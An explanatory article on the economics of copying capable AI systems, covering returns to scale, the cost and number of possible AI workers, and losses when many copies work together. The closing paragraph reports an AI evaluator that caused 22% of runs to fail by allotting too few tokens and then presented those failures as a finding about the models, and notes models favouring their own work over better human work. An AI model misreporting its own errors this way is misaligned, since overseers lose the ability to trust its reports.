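# Returns to scale from copying capable AI systems, and economic growth after automation

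## What changes when a skilled worker can be copied

Returns to scale describe how much output rises when every input to production grows by the same factor. If a firm doubles its buildings, machines, materials and staff and gets exactly twice the output, its returns are constant. Returns are increasing if output more than doubles and decreasing if it less than doubles. The concept comes from the economics of factories and nations, but it now matters to a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). The owner of an AI system that can do a skilled job can run many copies of it, whereas an employer can't copy an accountant or a chemist.

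Economists disagree about how fast an economy would grow with such copies at work. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even that widespread automation would make growth roughly ten times faster before the century ends. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, expected AI to speed up growth but found sustained growth at that pace hard to imagine. The two works share most of their basic theory but disagree about which of its assumptions would still hold.

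### Software, hardware and surroundings

The software is the cheap part of copying an AI system. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can duplicate it for almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the trillion weights of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, take up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte each.

To run a copy of the model, a company has to load the weights into the memory of specialised chips and supply those chips with power and cooling. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each loaded copy needs only a few dozen. Many users can share one loaded copy. For racks of 72 linked chips, Epoch AI calculated that total output keeps rising until about 870 people are using a rack at once, if their requests are fairly short. With inputs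 three times as long, the figure drops to 130. One user's session therefore takes up about a twelfth of a chip in the first case and more than half a chip in the second, so the hardware cost of one more copy depends heavily on what the copy is doing. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and servers, clusters and data-centre buildings add substantial further costs.

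The useful unit for economics is the *AI worker*, which is one running copy of an AI system together with the computing hardware (and the robot body, if the job needs one) to do one person's work. AI workers are hard to count. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the main model of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, so the model's output would equal that of 80 million people. But the model used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's,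 gives about 100,000.

Newer projections are larger because there is more hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough copies of the most capable models to match the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. This estimate assumes the copies run day and night, and delays in building data centres could delay the use of some of the chips. None of these figures counts the jobs that AI could take over, since current systems cannot do everything that the people in those jobs do.

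A running copy of a chemist's skill also needs a laboratory, reagents, a fume hood, and colleagues who know what the customer ordered, none of which come with the model file or the chips. Some office work requires little more than a computer account, but in construction or mining these other inputs make up most of the cost.

### The second factory

Economists relate all these inputs to output with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the Nobel laureate's work on growth, writes it in its most general form as

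Y = F(A, X)

where Y is output, X is a list of all the physical and human inputs, and A is the stock of ideas: designs, recipes, methods, computer code.

The case for constant returns rests on a thought experiment, the replication argument. Suppose a firm wants to double its production of computers. It can build an identical factory across the street and fill it with equivalent workers, machines and materials. The second factory should produce what the first one does, so doubling everything in X doubles Y. For any factor m,

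F(A, mX) = mY

Jones reasonably calls this argument a useful benchmark, but it holds only if the firm duplicates everything, including the site, the suppliers and the managers' attention. If the firm copies only some inputs, there is no reason to expect output to double.

One input in that equation, the computer's design, stayed the same because both factories can use it. Ideas are *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everybody else. Objects are rival, since two factories cannot use the same machine at the same time. One of Romer's favourite examples was oral rehydration therapy, a solution of salts, minerals and sugar that saves children from dying of diarrhoea. Someone has to buy more salts when they run out, but any number of people can keep using the same recipe.

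Non-rivalry turns constant returns into increasing ones. If doubling the objects doubles output, then doubling the objects and improving the ideas more than doubles it. If one factory makes 100 computers, two with the same design make 200. With a new design that yields 10% more from the same inputs, the two make 220, and the firm needs to develop that design only once. In symbols, F(mA, mX) > mY. Jones illustrates the effect on living standards by comparing one more computer, which makes one worker more productive, with the code for the first spreadsheet, which could do the same for any number of workers. Patents and secrecy can restrict the use of an idea, and societies can lose ideas, as happened with Roman concrete, but neither changes this logic.

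The Foundation for American Innovation raised a different objection, that increasing returns in one line of business may not add up to increasing returns for an economy. Its example is a pizzeria that spends its revenue on making pizza more efficiently. Eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and a better way of making pizza may not help with those. This is a fair point about how much an average idea is worth outside the business where it arose, but it doesn't apply to the second factory, which needs no new ideas.

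AI changes which side of the line a skill falls on. Jones puts human skill among the objects, and rightly: while a surgeon is operating on one patient, the others wait, and training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first. The skill in an AI model's weights is non-rival. The developer pays for training once and can then use the result on as many chips as it can get. Epoch AI argued that this gives AI a source of increasing returns that human workers lack. A company with twice the chips can run twice as many copies, and it can also use the extra chips to train a better model, so that each copy gets more done. In Epoch AI's formula, the output of an AI system is proportional to

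I × T^c

where I is the computing power spent on running the model, T the computing power spent on training it, and c a number that measures how well extra training stands in for extra running. Epoch AI's earlier work put c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling both I and T multiplies output by four.

The fourfold return on a doubling holds only within narrow limits. Developers can typically trade training compute for running compute over only a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some point more training doesn't improve a model's performance on a given task. The formula also assumes fixed prices, although a large increase in the supply of a product tends to lower its price. Finally, the formula covers only what the AI system itself produces, such as lines of code, and excludes the work done in laboratories and on building sites.

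### Why labour sets the pace today

Rich countries know how to build second factories, but they cannot grow as fast as they like this way because they run out of people to work in them. Machines are an *accumulable* input, meaning that a country can turn part of this year's output into more machines next year, but it cannot make more workers this way.

How much this hurts depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A high value means that firms readily swap one input for the other when relative prices change. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. For example, a haulage firm with one lorry per driver gains almost nothing from a second lorry for each. Jones gives a similar example from computing in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer now has 100 million times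 as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

For capital and labour as a whole, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory, take σ today to be no higher than 1. The borderline value of exactly 1 gives the most widely used production function in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

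Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), and L is the number of workers. A now stands for total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy produces from a given combination of capital and labour. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both K and L doubles Y, which is the replication argument in algebraic form. If each unit of capital and labour is paid what the last unit adds to output, owners of capital receive a share α of national income and workers receive 1−α.

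A small invented economy makes this concrete.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year | Y | 100 |
| Capital | K | 300 |
| Workers | L | 100 |
| Capital's share of income | α | 0.4 |
| Labour share | 1−α | 0.6 |
| Share of output saved and invested | s | 20% |
| Share of capital that wears out each year | δ | 5% |

Many workers on one problem get in each other's way. The exponent λ measures this, so n workers achieve n^λ times as much as one. The parameter β is the rate at which new ideas get harder to find.

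Workers in this economy earn a total of 60 a year, and the owners of capital earn 40. If capital grows while the number of workers and the technology stay the same, the first 300 units of extra capital raise output by 32, the next 300 by 23, and the 300 after that by 19. Each new machine adds less than the one before because there are fewer workers per machine.

Saving cannot overcome this. The economy invests 20 a year and loses 15 to wear and tear, so its capital grows by 5, or 1.7%, and its output by about 0.7%. Wear grows in proportion to capital, but output grows more slowly, so eventually replacement takes up the whole 20% of output that is invested. Growth stops at that point, when capital is four times output. Output is then about 121, so a country that relied only on saving and building would become about 21% richer over many decades.

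Real economies have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek put this improvement at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution, and Jones gives the same figure for American growth over the past 150 years. At that pace, the saving and depreciation rates in the table would keep capital at about 2.9 times output, close to the example's starting value of 3.

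People were once something like an accumulable input. For most of history the food supply limited the population, so higher output led to more people, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output again. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this loop a reasonable explanation for why growth sped up over the centuries, though they acknowledge a dispute over how reliable the data from the distant past are. The loop ended with the demographic transition, which their summary of earlier work places around 1900, when rising incomes stopped leading to more children. Since then, societies have used higher output to get more machines and better schools, but not more workers.

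Output could again buy more workers, this time in the form of AI. Computing capacity, the main component of an AI worker, is already growing faster than any population could. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that worldwide capacity from AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 a year since 2022. In a more recent one-year comparison, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, so hardware counts alone can understate how quickly the number of possible copies rises. Whether national output could follow depends on what an AI worker costs and how much of a person's job it can do.

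### Levels and rates

Forecasts about AI often mix up claims about the *level* of output ("AI will double what the economy produces") with claims about its *rate* of growth ("the economy will grow by 10% a year"). The growth rate implied by a change in level depends on how long the change takes. If output multiplies by M over t years, the annual growth rate is M^(1/t) − 1. Over 15 years, a doubling is growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise is 16.6%.

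| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 135 |
| 3% | 23 | 156 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 200 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 418 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 5,119 |

Gains from different sources multiply. If an economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and AI gradually doubles output relative to that path over 15 years, output grows by a factor of 1.02 × 1.047 each year, or about 6.8%.

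The last row of the table is the usual threshold for *explosive growth*, about ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu define it as world output exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a fast recovery from a disaster doesn't count. *Superexponential* growth means that the percentage rate itself keeps rising, for example from 2% to 2.1% to 2.2%. It need not be explosive, and explosive growth at a steady rate above 30% a year is not superexponential.

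Compounding supports the sceptics who call 30% annual growth staggering. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who observed that ordinary world growth of about 3.5% a year would make the economy about 30 times larger in a century, and that nobody could achieve this by producing 30 times as much of the same things. At 30% a year, that expansion would take 13 years. If nothing else added to growth, a single tenfold gain from AI would have to arrive in under nine years to produce 30% annual growth, and growth would then fall back to whatever rate the economy could sustain without it.

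## Growth when workers can be built like machines

The baseline calculation assumes that an AI worker can do everything a human worker does and that anyone can buy one at a known price. No AI system on the market in 2026 meets that description, but economists start here because the arithmetic is simple and readers can then see how each added complication changes the result.

### Adding workers once

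Suppose that 100 AI workers arrive in the example economy free of charge and join the 100 people already there. Machines and buildings stay at 300. Labour has an exponent of 0.6 in the production function, so output rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52, from 100 to 152. Each worker now has half as much equipment, so output per worker falls by about a quarter, and the yearly wage falls with it, from 0.60 to 0.45.

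The economy then invests 20% of its output of 152, or about 30 a year, which is twice what it loses to wear. The capital stock initially grows by 5% a year, up from 1.7%, and reaches 600 after about 23 years. Output is then 200, double the starting figure, and the wage is back at 0.60. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration: if the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their starting level once the economy has built the extra capital.

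This gain is large, but it raises the level of output rather than the long-run growth rate. Half of it comes at once, the rest takes more than two decades, and growth then fades as it would have without the added AI workers. Continued growth of this kind requires adding, and paying for, more AI workers every year.

### Buying workers out of output

Let c be the price of one AI worker, including hardware. A person in the example economy produces one unit of output a year, so c = 1 means an AI worker costs as much as a person produces in a year.

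Investors can now put their savings into machines or into AI workers. One more unit of output spent on machines adds αY/K to yearly output, and one more unit spent on AI workers adds (1−α)Y/(cL). If AI workers add more, investors buy AI workers until the two are equal, which happens when

K / (cL) = α / (1−α)

In the example economy this means that 40% of all wealth is in machines and buildings and 60% is in AI workers. Call total wealth W. Then K is αW and L is (1−α)W/c. (People are still working too, but after enough years of growth they are a tiny part of L, so the formula leaves them out.) Putting both expressions into the Cobb–Douglas function gives

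Y = A · α^α · ((1−α)/c)^(1−α) · W

Output is now proportional to wealth. The workers multiply along with the machines, so the diminishing returns of the original economy are gone. Each year wealth grows by the share of output that people save, sY, and shrinks by wear, δW. Dividing by W gives the growth rate:

growth = s · A · ((1−α)/c)^(1−α) · α^α − δ

In the example economy, A is set to 0.644 so that 300 units of capital and 100 workers produce 100 units of output. If an AI worker costs one year of a person's output, new investment adds 6.6% a year to wealth and depreciation removes 5%, so the economy grows by about 1.6% a year. If an AI worker costs a tenth of that, investment adds 26% a year and growth rises to about 21%.

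In the first result, growth of 1.6% a year continues indefinitely with no new technology and no additional people. The capital stock in the original economy was already growing slightly faster, at 1.7% a year, but that growth was slowing and would have stopped when output reached 121.

Chips wear out much faster than buildings, which slows growth. If AI workers lose 30% of their value each year and everything else loses 5%, average wear is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%, or 20%. At every price, the growth rate is then 15 percentage points lower than it would be if AI workers also lost only 5%.

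| Cost of an AI worker (years of a person's output) | Growth if everything wears at 5% | Growth if AI workers wear at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | none |
| 0.5 | 5% | none |
| 0.2 | 12% | none |
| 0.1 | 21% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 49% | 34% |

"None" means that investment could not replace AI workers as fast as they wear out. The figures in the last column are slightly too low, because firms would respond by holding more long-lived equipment and fewer AI workers. At a cost of 0.1, that adjustment adds back about one percentage point.

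The formula gives the economy's long-run growth rate, and growth in the first few years would be faster. At a cost of 0.1 and 5% wear, the first year's investment of 20 buys 200 AI workers. The labour force triples and output rises to about 190. If investors keep buying only AI workers, output is about seven times its starting level after five years. By then, forty workers share the equipment that one worker used to have. Output stays high in the Cobb–Douglas function because its elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, but a building site with forty labourers per shovel would not produce much. With an elasticity below 1, early growth would be slower, so these early figures are less reliable than the long-run rate.

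If the price keeps falling, the growth rate rises every year, making growth superexponential. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing hardware halves about every 2.5 years. Four halvings in ten years would reduce c from 1 to one sixteenth and raise the example economy's growth rate from 1.6% to about 30%.

The economist Robin Hanson made the first calculation of this kind in 2001. In Hanson's model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, intelligent machines are expensive at first and take over only the tasks where they have the greatest advantage over people. As computers get cheaper, machines end up doing most jobs. Output grows by 4.3% a year before that transition and on the order of 40% a year afterwards, roughly as fast as computing capacity was improving. Hanson meant the parameters to be conservative, and the result depends mostly on assuming that hardware keeps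 getting cheaper at its historical rate.

### Output in proportion to capital

Trammell and Korinek reduce the same idea to its limiting case, in which capital and labour are perfect substitutes. With lower-case letters to keep their symbols apart from TFP, their production function is

Y = aK + bL

where a is what one unit of capital produces in a year and b is what one person produces. If the output in question is machines, a is simply the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The human contribution, bL, stays the same size while aK compounds, so growth approaches s·a − δ and the labour share falls towards zero. The formula for buildable workers has exactly this form. In the example economy a is 0.33 when an AI worker costs one year of output and 1.31 when it costs a tenth of that.

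Growth is exponential even if *a* is constant, and superexponential if technology raises *a*. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the superexponential case with robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

In this case, wages need not rise even when the economy grows fast. Nobody will pay a person more than it costs to get the same work from a machine, and an AI worker only has to earn the return that its price could have earned elsewhere. In the example economy, the human wage settles at a × c, which is 0.33 a year when an AI worker costs 1 and 0.13 when it costs 0.1, compared with 0.60 today. This result depends on machines being perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are close but imperfect substitutes, wages rise quickly along with output, because the huge stock of capital still makes human work slightly more valuable.

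Capital could grow this way even if some work still needed people. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build machines unaided, while consumer goods still need human labour in the usual Cobb–Douglas proportions. Consumption then grows α times as fast as capital. If capital grew by 21% a year, consumption in an economy like the example would grow by about 8%, and workers in the consumer sector would keep their 60% share. They set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer goods. With a lower elasticity, the need for human labour would limit consumption however many machines there were.

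### Why expensive robots eventually pay

So far the price of an AI worker has decided everything. Trammell and Korinek add a result, which they trace partly to Hanson, about what happens if the price never falls. An investor in the example economy can buy ordinary capital and earn 40/300, or 13.3% a year before wear. An AI worker does work for which a person would be paid 0.60 a year. The two investments are equally good when 0.60/c equals 0.133, which is at a price of 4.5 years of output. In general, AI workers are worth building when

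c < (K/L) × (1−α)/α

Technological progress raises capital per worker, and wages with it. If wages grow 2% a year, the highest price worth paying for an AI worker doubles every 35 years. An AI worker that costs 45 years of a person's current output, ten times too much today, would become worth buying after about 116 years even if nobody found a cheaper way to make one. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that can do all human work can be built at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

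A profitable AI worker can still be far too expensive to produce fast growth. At a price of 4.5 years of output, each unit of wealth yields 0.133 a year, and reinvesting a fifth of that does not cover 5% annual depreciation. To sustain growth without new technology, AI workers must cost less than about 1.6 years of output, and growth reaches 30% only when they cost less than about 0.06. Improving technology closes the gap slowly. TFP growth of 1.2% a year is enough to raise output per person by 2% a year in an ordinary economy, but at that pace an economy with AI workers priced at 1 would take about 140 years to reach 30% growth. The argument from wages therefore gives good reason to expect the transition at some point, but forecasting whether it will happen in the next few decades requires an estimate of the price of AI workers.

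### What an AI worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu made such an estimate for the United States. They used a labour share of 0.7, a capital stock of $70 trillion and a workforce of 165 million, and they left out both wear and technological progress. Under those assumptions growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Solving the growth formula for c gives an exponent of 1 divided by the labour share of 0.7. At a saving rate of 20%, the threshold is about $15,000 per AI worker. American output is about $29 trillion a year, or $176,000 per worker, so the threshold is roughly 9% of a worker's annual output. In the example economy without wear, growth reaches 30% at a similar cost, 8% of a year's output.

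Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the price of an AI worker from the computing power of the human brain. They took a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, and assumed that AI software would be as efficient. For hardware they used the H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time, which they assumed performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second and costs $30,000. They also assumed that the chip runs at 40% of its capacity for three years and uses $30,000 of energy. This gave them about $15,000 per AI worker, which matches the threshold for a saving rate of 20%, a rate they describe as in line with Western history.

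The arithmetic has a problem because it gives the yearly cost of an AI worker, while the growth formula needs the price of buying one outright. At 40% of capacity, one chip does the work of 1.6 brains, so $60,000 pays for 1.6 AI workers for three years, or one AI worker for about $12,500 a year. On these figures, the purchase price of an AI worker is about $19,000 for the chip alone, or $37,500 with three years of energy paid in advance.

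More recent prices point to the same range. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, so the capital cost is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or about $31,000 per AI worker. Energy costs much less than Erdil and Besiroglu assumed. The site's power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts comes to about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which costs $1,400 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the $10,000 they budgeted.

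Accounting for working hours brings the estimate back down. A data centre runs 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. If there is useful work to do at night and at weekends, one always-on copy works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, and the hardware cost of one person's hours drops from $31,000 to about $7,400. Erdil and Besiroglu did not count this advantage.

The saving rate needed for 30% growth depends heavily on which of these prices is right. The last column includes wear of 30% a year, which doubles the required saving rate.

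| Price of an AI worker | Saving rate needed, no wear | Saving rate needed, 30% wear |
|---|---|---|
| $7,400 (2026 hardware, used around the clock) | 12% | 24% |
| $15,000 (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 20% | 40% |
| $31,000 (2026 hardware, one person's job per copy) | 33% | 66% |
| $150,000 | 100% | impossible |

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that East Asian countries have saved 40% of their output, but a rate of 66% is much higher. How people would actually change their saving is a separate question, but the table shows that different defensible hardware prices can lead to opposite conclusions.

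The brain estimate is even less certain than the prices. At the higher figure of 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs ten times as much, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth then looks unlikely at current prices. But they also note that a developer can copy its best system instead of hiring from a wide range of ability, and that software could keep improving after it becomes as efficient as a brain.

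Rental prices offer a check that does not rely on comparisons with the brain. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the open model Kimi K2.6. A session that produces 35 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year produces 252 million tokens, which at those rates would cost about $15,000 with Opus 4.7 or $3,000 with Kimi K2.6. Both are well below a typical American salary, but these models can do only parts of a job, which is less than the AI worker in the baseline case can do.

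The price of any fixed level of AI ability is also falling quickly. Emberson and Roodman, whose findings appear in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, measured a drop of about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. One thirteenfold drop from c = 1 would raise growth in the example economy from 1.6% to 26%. But their measurement covers only five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and nobody has a comparable series for whole occupations.

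Many jobs also require a physical body. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of industrial robots for tasks such as spot welding at about $100,000 each, but left them out of their estimate because mass production could make them much cheaper. Adding $100,000 to the $31,000 for computing brings the price to about three quarters of a year's output per worker, and growth in the example economy falls to about 3%, so for manual work the price of the body matters more than the price of the chips. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, stress that robots, unlike software, have to be built in factories.

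All these calculations assume that buyers can get as many chips as they want at today's price. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they ignored how demand affects the price of computing. In their baseline case, 60% of investment, or 12% of GDP, goes into AI workers. Epoch AI estimates that American spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, after doubling during the AI boom. The United States would have to increase that share almost ninefold to reach 12%, and whether chip factories and power grids could keep up depends on physical limits. Slow construction would reduce growth less. When Erdil and Besiroglu ran their model with investments that take several years to become productive, the predicted growth rate fell only slightly.

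### How many AI workers today's hardware could run

The brain estimate also gives a quick count of potential AI workers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. At 1.6 AI workers each, that is about 24 million. Trammell and Korinek, who count only Nvidia's chips, get about 10 million for early 2026. They note that this is close to the number of human researchers in the world, and that the capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Both counts depend on software as efficient as the brain, which nobody has written.

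Epoch AI instead estimated how many tokens existing chips could produce with an existing model. It considered 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, all running Kimi K2.6. A language model first processes the whole input at once, and how fast the chips can do arithmetic limits the speed of this stage. It then produces the answer one token at a time. The chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token, so this stage is limited by how fast they can move data. Operators overlap the two stages, using idle arithmetic capacity to start on the next batch of requests while the chips are still generating the current answers.

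In theory, a rack of 72 chips could produce more than 600,000 tokens a second this way on short requests. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed, which lowered the figure to 400,000. Across all the Blackwell chips, the total is between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending mostly on the length of the requests. The low end applies to inputs of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of AI agents working through large collections of files or code.

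Epoch AI assumes that users will accept no less than 35 tokens a second. At that speed the chips could run between 14 million and 570 million sessions at once, and the lower number applies to agents doing extended work. Forty per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents, at $50,000 each, cost $300 billion, or about $21,000 for each of the 14 million sessions, which is close to the brain-based estimate. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the range of each input is so wide.

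Counts based on arithmetic alone leave out the memory limit. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) therefore also rates chips on memory and on communication between chips. Capacity is also growing too fast for any count to stay current. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, and demand about tenfold.

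Projections for the end of 2027 are accordingly much higher. Epoch AI expects the memory chips shipped by then to support between 33 and 171 million leading-model agents at once. Agents can run around the clock, so multiplying by 4.2 gives Li and Bye's range, which is equivalent to the weekly hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model. The American labour force is 165 million, so even the hours of 140 million full-time employees would nearly double the hours worked in the United States. If each of those hours were as productive as a person's, the result would resemble the one-off doubling of workers in the example economy, which raised output by 52% before any capital was added.

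The counts don't show whether that condition is met, because they measure only hours of operation. They leave out how much of a job the agent can finish, how often a person has to correct it, and how much a very large number of copies would lose in coordinating their work. They also include every chip as available to run agents, although developers need some of their hardware for research and for training new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks these uses separately for that reason.

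Customers may not want that much AI labour at current prices either. Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the projected hardware serves paying customers. At today's prices, that share would still bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows even faster than it has so far, prices will fall or many of the chips will earn no revenue.

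## How output rises with the number of copies

In the baseline, a thousand AI workers count as a thousand workers. This assumption is fair when their jobs are separate. If each copy answers calls from its own customers, twice as many copies can answer twice as many calls. The assumption is often wrong when the copies work on one product, such as a new aircraft or a large piece of software, because they also have to keep each other informed, wait for each other's parts and fix whatever doesn't fit.

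A group of n copies does the work of n^λ separate workers, where the exponent λ measures the loss from working in parallel. An exponent below 1 is called the *parallelization penalty*. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of copies raises their output by 74%, ten copies do the work of 6.3 workers, and a million do the work of about 63,000.

A single exponent is convenient for growth calculations, but it combines losses with different causes. Communication takes time, copies repeat each other's work, and they make the same mistakes. Better management can reduce the time spent on communication and repeated work, but it does little about mistakes that every copy makes.

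### Communication and management

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide their labour. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually the tighter limit. In their model, a team of n people has a net output per member of

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is the output per member before coordination costs. It rises with n because in a larger team each member covers fewer tasks and gets better at them, and it rises with H, the general knowledge available. C is the coordination cost per member, and Becker and Murphy give several reasons why it also rises with n. Members have more reason to shirk when each gets a smaller share of the output, and a specialist whose part is indispensable can hold out for more money. Having more specialists also makes it more likely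 that a part arrives late or that someone acts on misleading information.

A team is at its best size when the gain from one more member's specialisation equals the extra cost of coordination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a team of n members, output per member before coordination costs (B) is n^0.2 and the coordination cost per member (C) is 0.01 × n. Net output per member, B − C, is 1.48 in a team of ten, peaks at 1.69 in a team of 42, and falls to 0.89 in a team of 200. Halving the coordination cost raises the best size to about 100 and the peak to 2.01. About two thirds of the increase in peak output per member is a direct saving that a team of 42 would also get, and the rest comes from enlarging the team.

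Copies of an AI system may be easier to coordinate than people, but they may also gain less from specialising. Becker and Murphy assume that workers start out identical and become different through practice, as a surgeon does by operating every day. A copy of a well-trained AI system already has the skills of many specialists, so dividing the work among several copies adds less skill than it would among people. In Becker and Murphy's model, B then rises more slowly with n, and the best team is smaller.

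The communication bill itself is easy to work out for AI systems because developers can count tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, an audit of research on teams of language models, does this for a debate in which K copies answer a question over T rounds and each reads everyone else's last answer before writing its next one. If f is the share of a single attempt's tokens that goes into the answer, the debate costs as much as

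KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × f

single attempts. With f at one half, a two-round debate among five copies costs as much as 20 attempts, or four per copy. Among fifty copies it costs 1,325, or more than 26 per copy.

Firms avoid this by having people report to managers instead of to everybody. Copies can also report to a copy acting as manager, but that manager then works from summaries. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that messages of limited length lose information and that the losses compound from one layer of an organisation to the next.

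### Duplicated effort

Suppose a hundred copies are looking for a way to make a battery cheaper, and each picks one of a hundred promising approaches at random. On average they try only about 63 different approaches, because some copies pick the same approach as others. A second hundred copies, also picking at random, would add only about 23 more. A manager could prevent the duplication by assigning approaches to copies, but only if somebody can list the approaches in advance.

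Copies of one model share the same training, so assuming that they choose at random may be too generous. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. If every copy starts with the same idea and sticks to it, a hundred copies explore little more than one does.

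In many jobs, copies can avoid duplicating each other's work. An insurer with a million claims to process, for example, can give each copy different claims.

### Shared errors

A firm with cheap copies can put the same question to many of them and average the answers. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are related. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If all the copies are equally accurate, the variance of the average of n answers is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one answer. With unrelated errors, it would be one divided by the number of answers. Setting the two equal gives

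effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation r between copies is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent opinions and a hundred are worth 4.8. The maximum is 1/r, which is 5 when r is 0.2 and 2 when r is 0.5. This limits what extra copies add to a judgement, such as whether a bridge design is safe, but not how many separate designs they can draw.

The errors a model makes on repeated attempts are at least partly independent, so a majority vote can correct some of them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed results by Choi and colleagues, who compared ways of using a model on 14 combinations of models and tests. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote over five attempts was right 74.7% of the time. When five copies debated instead of voting, they used more computing but scored only 71.5%.

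Conformity is one possible reason why discussion makes weak groups of copies more accurate and strong groups less accurate. Suppose that in each round of discussion, a copy with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and a copy with a right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. Accuracy then moves towards a/(a + b), wherever it started. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, it moves towards 75%. A group that begins at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but one that begins at 85% drops to 81%. The formula ignores how many other copies disagree with each copy, which probably affects whether real copies switch.

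Checking work is harder if the checker has the same blind spots as the author. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and another copy of the same model would probably have the same preference. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error in an earlier pilot of the test that such a reviewer might miss. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

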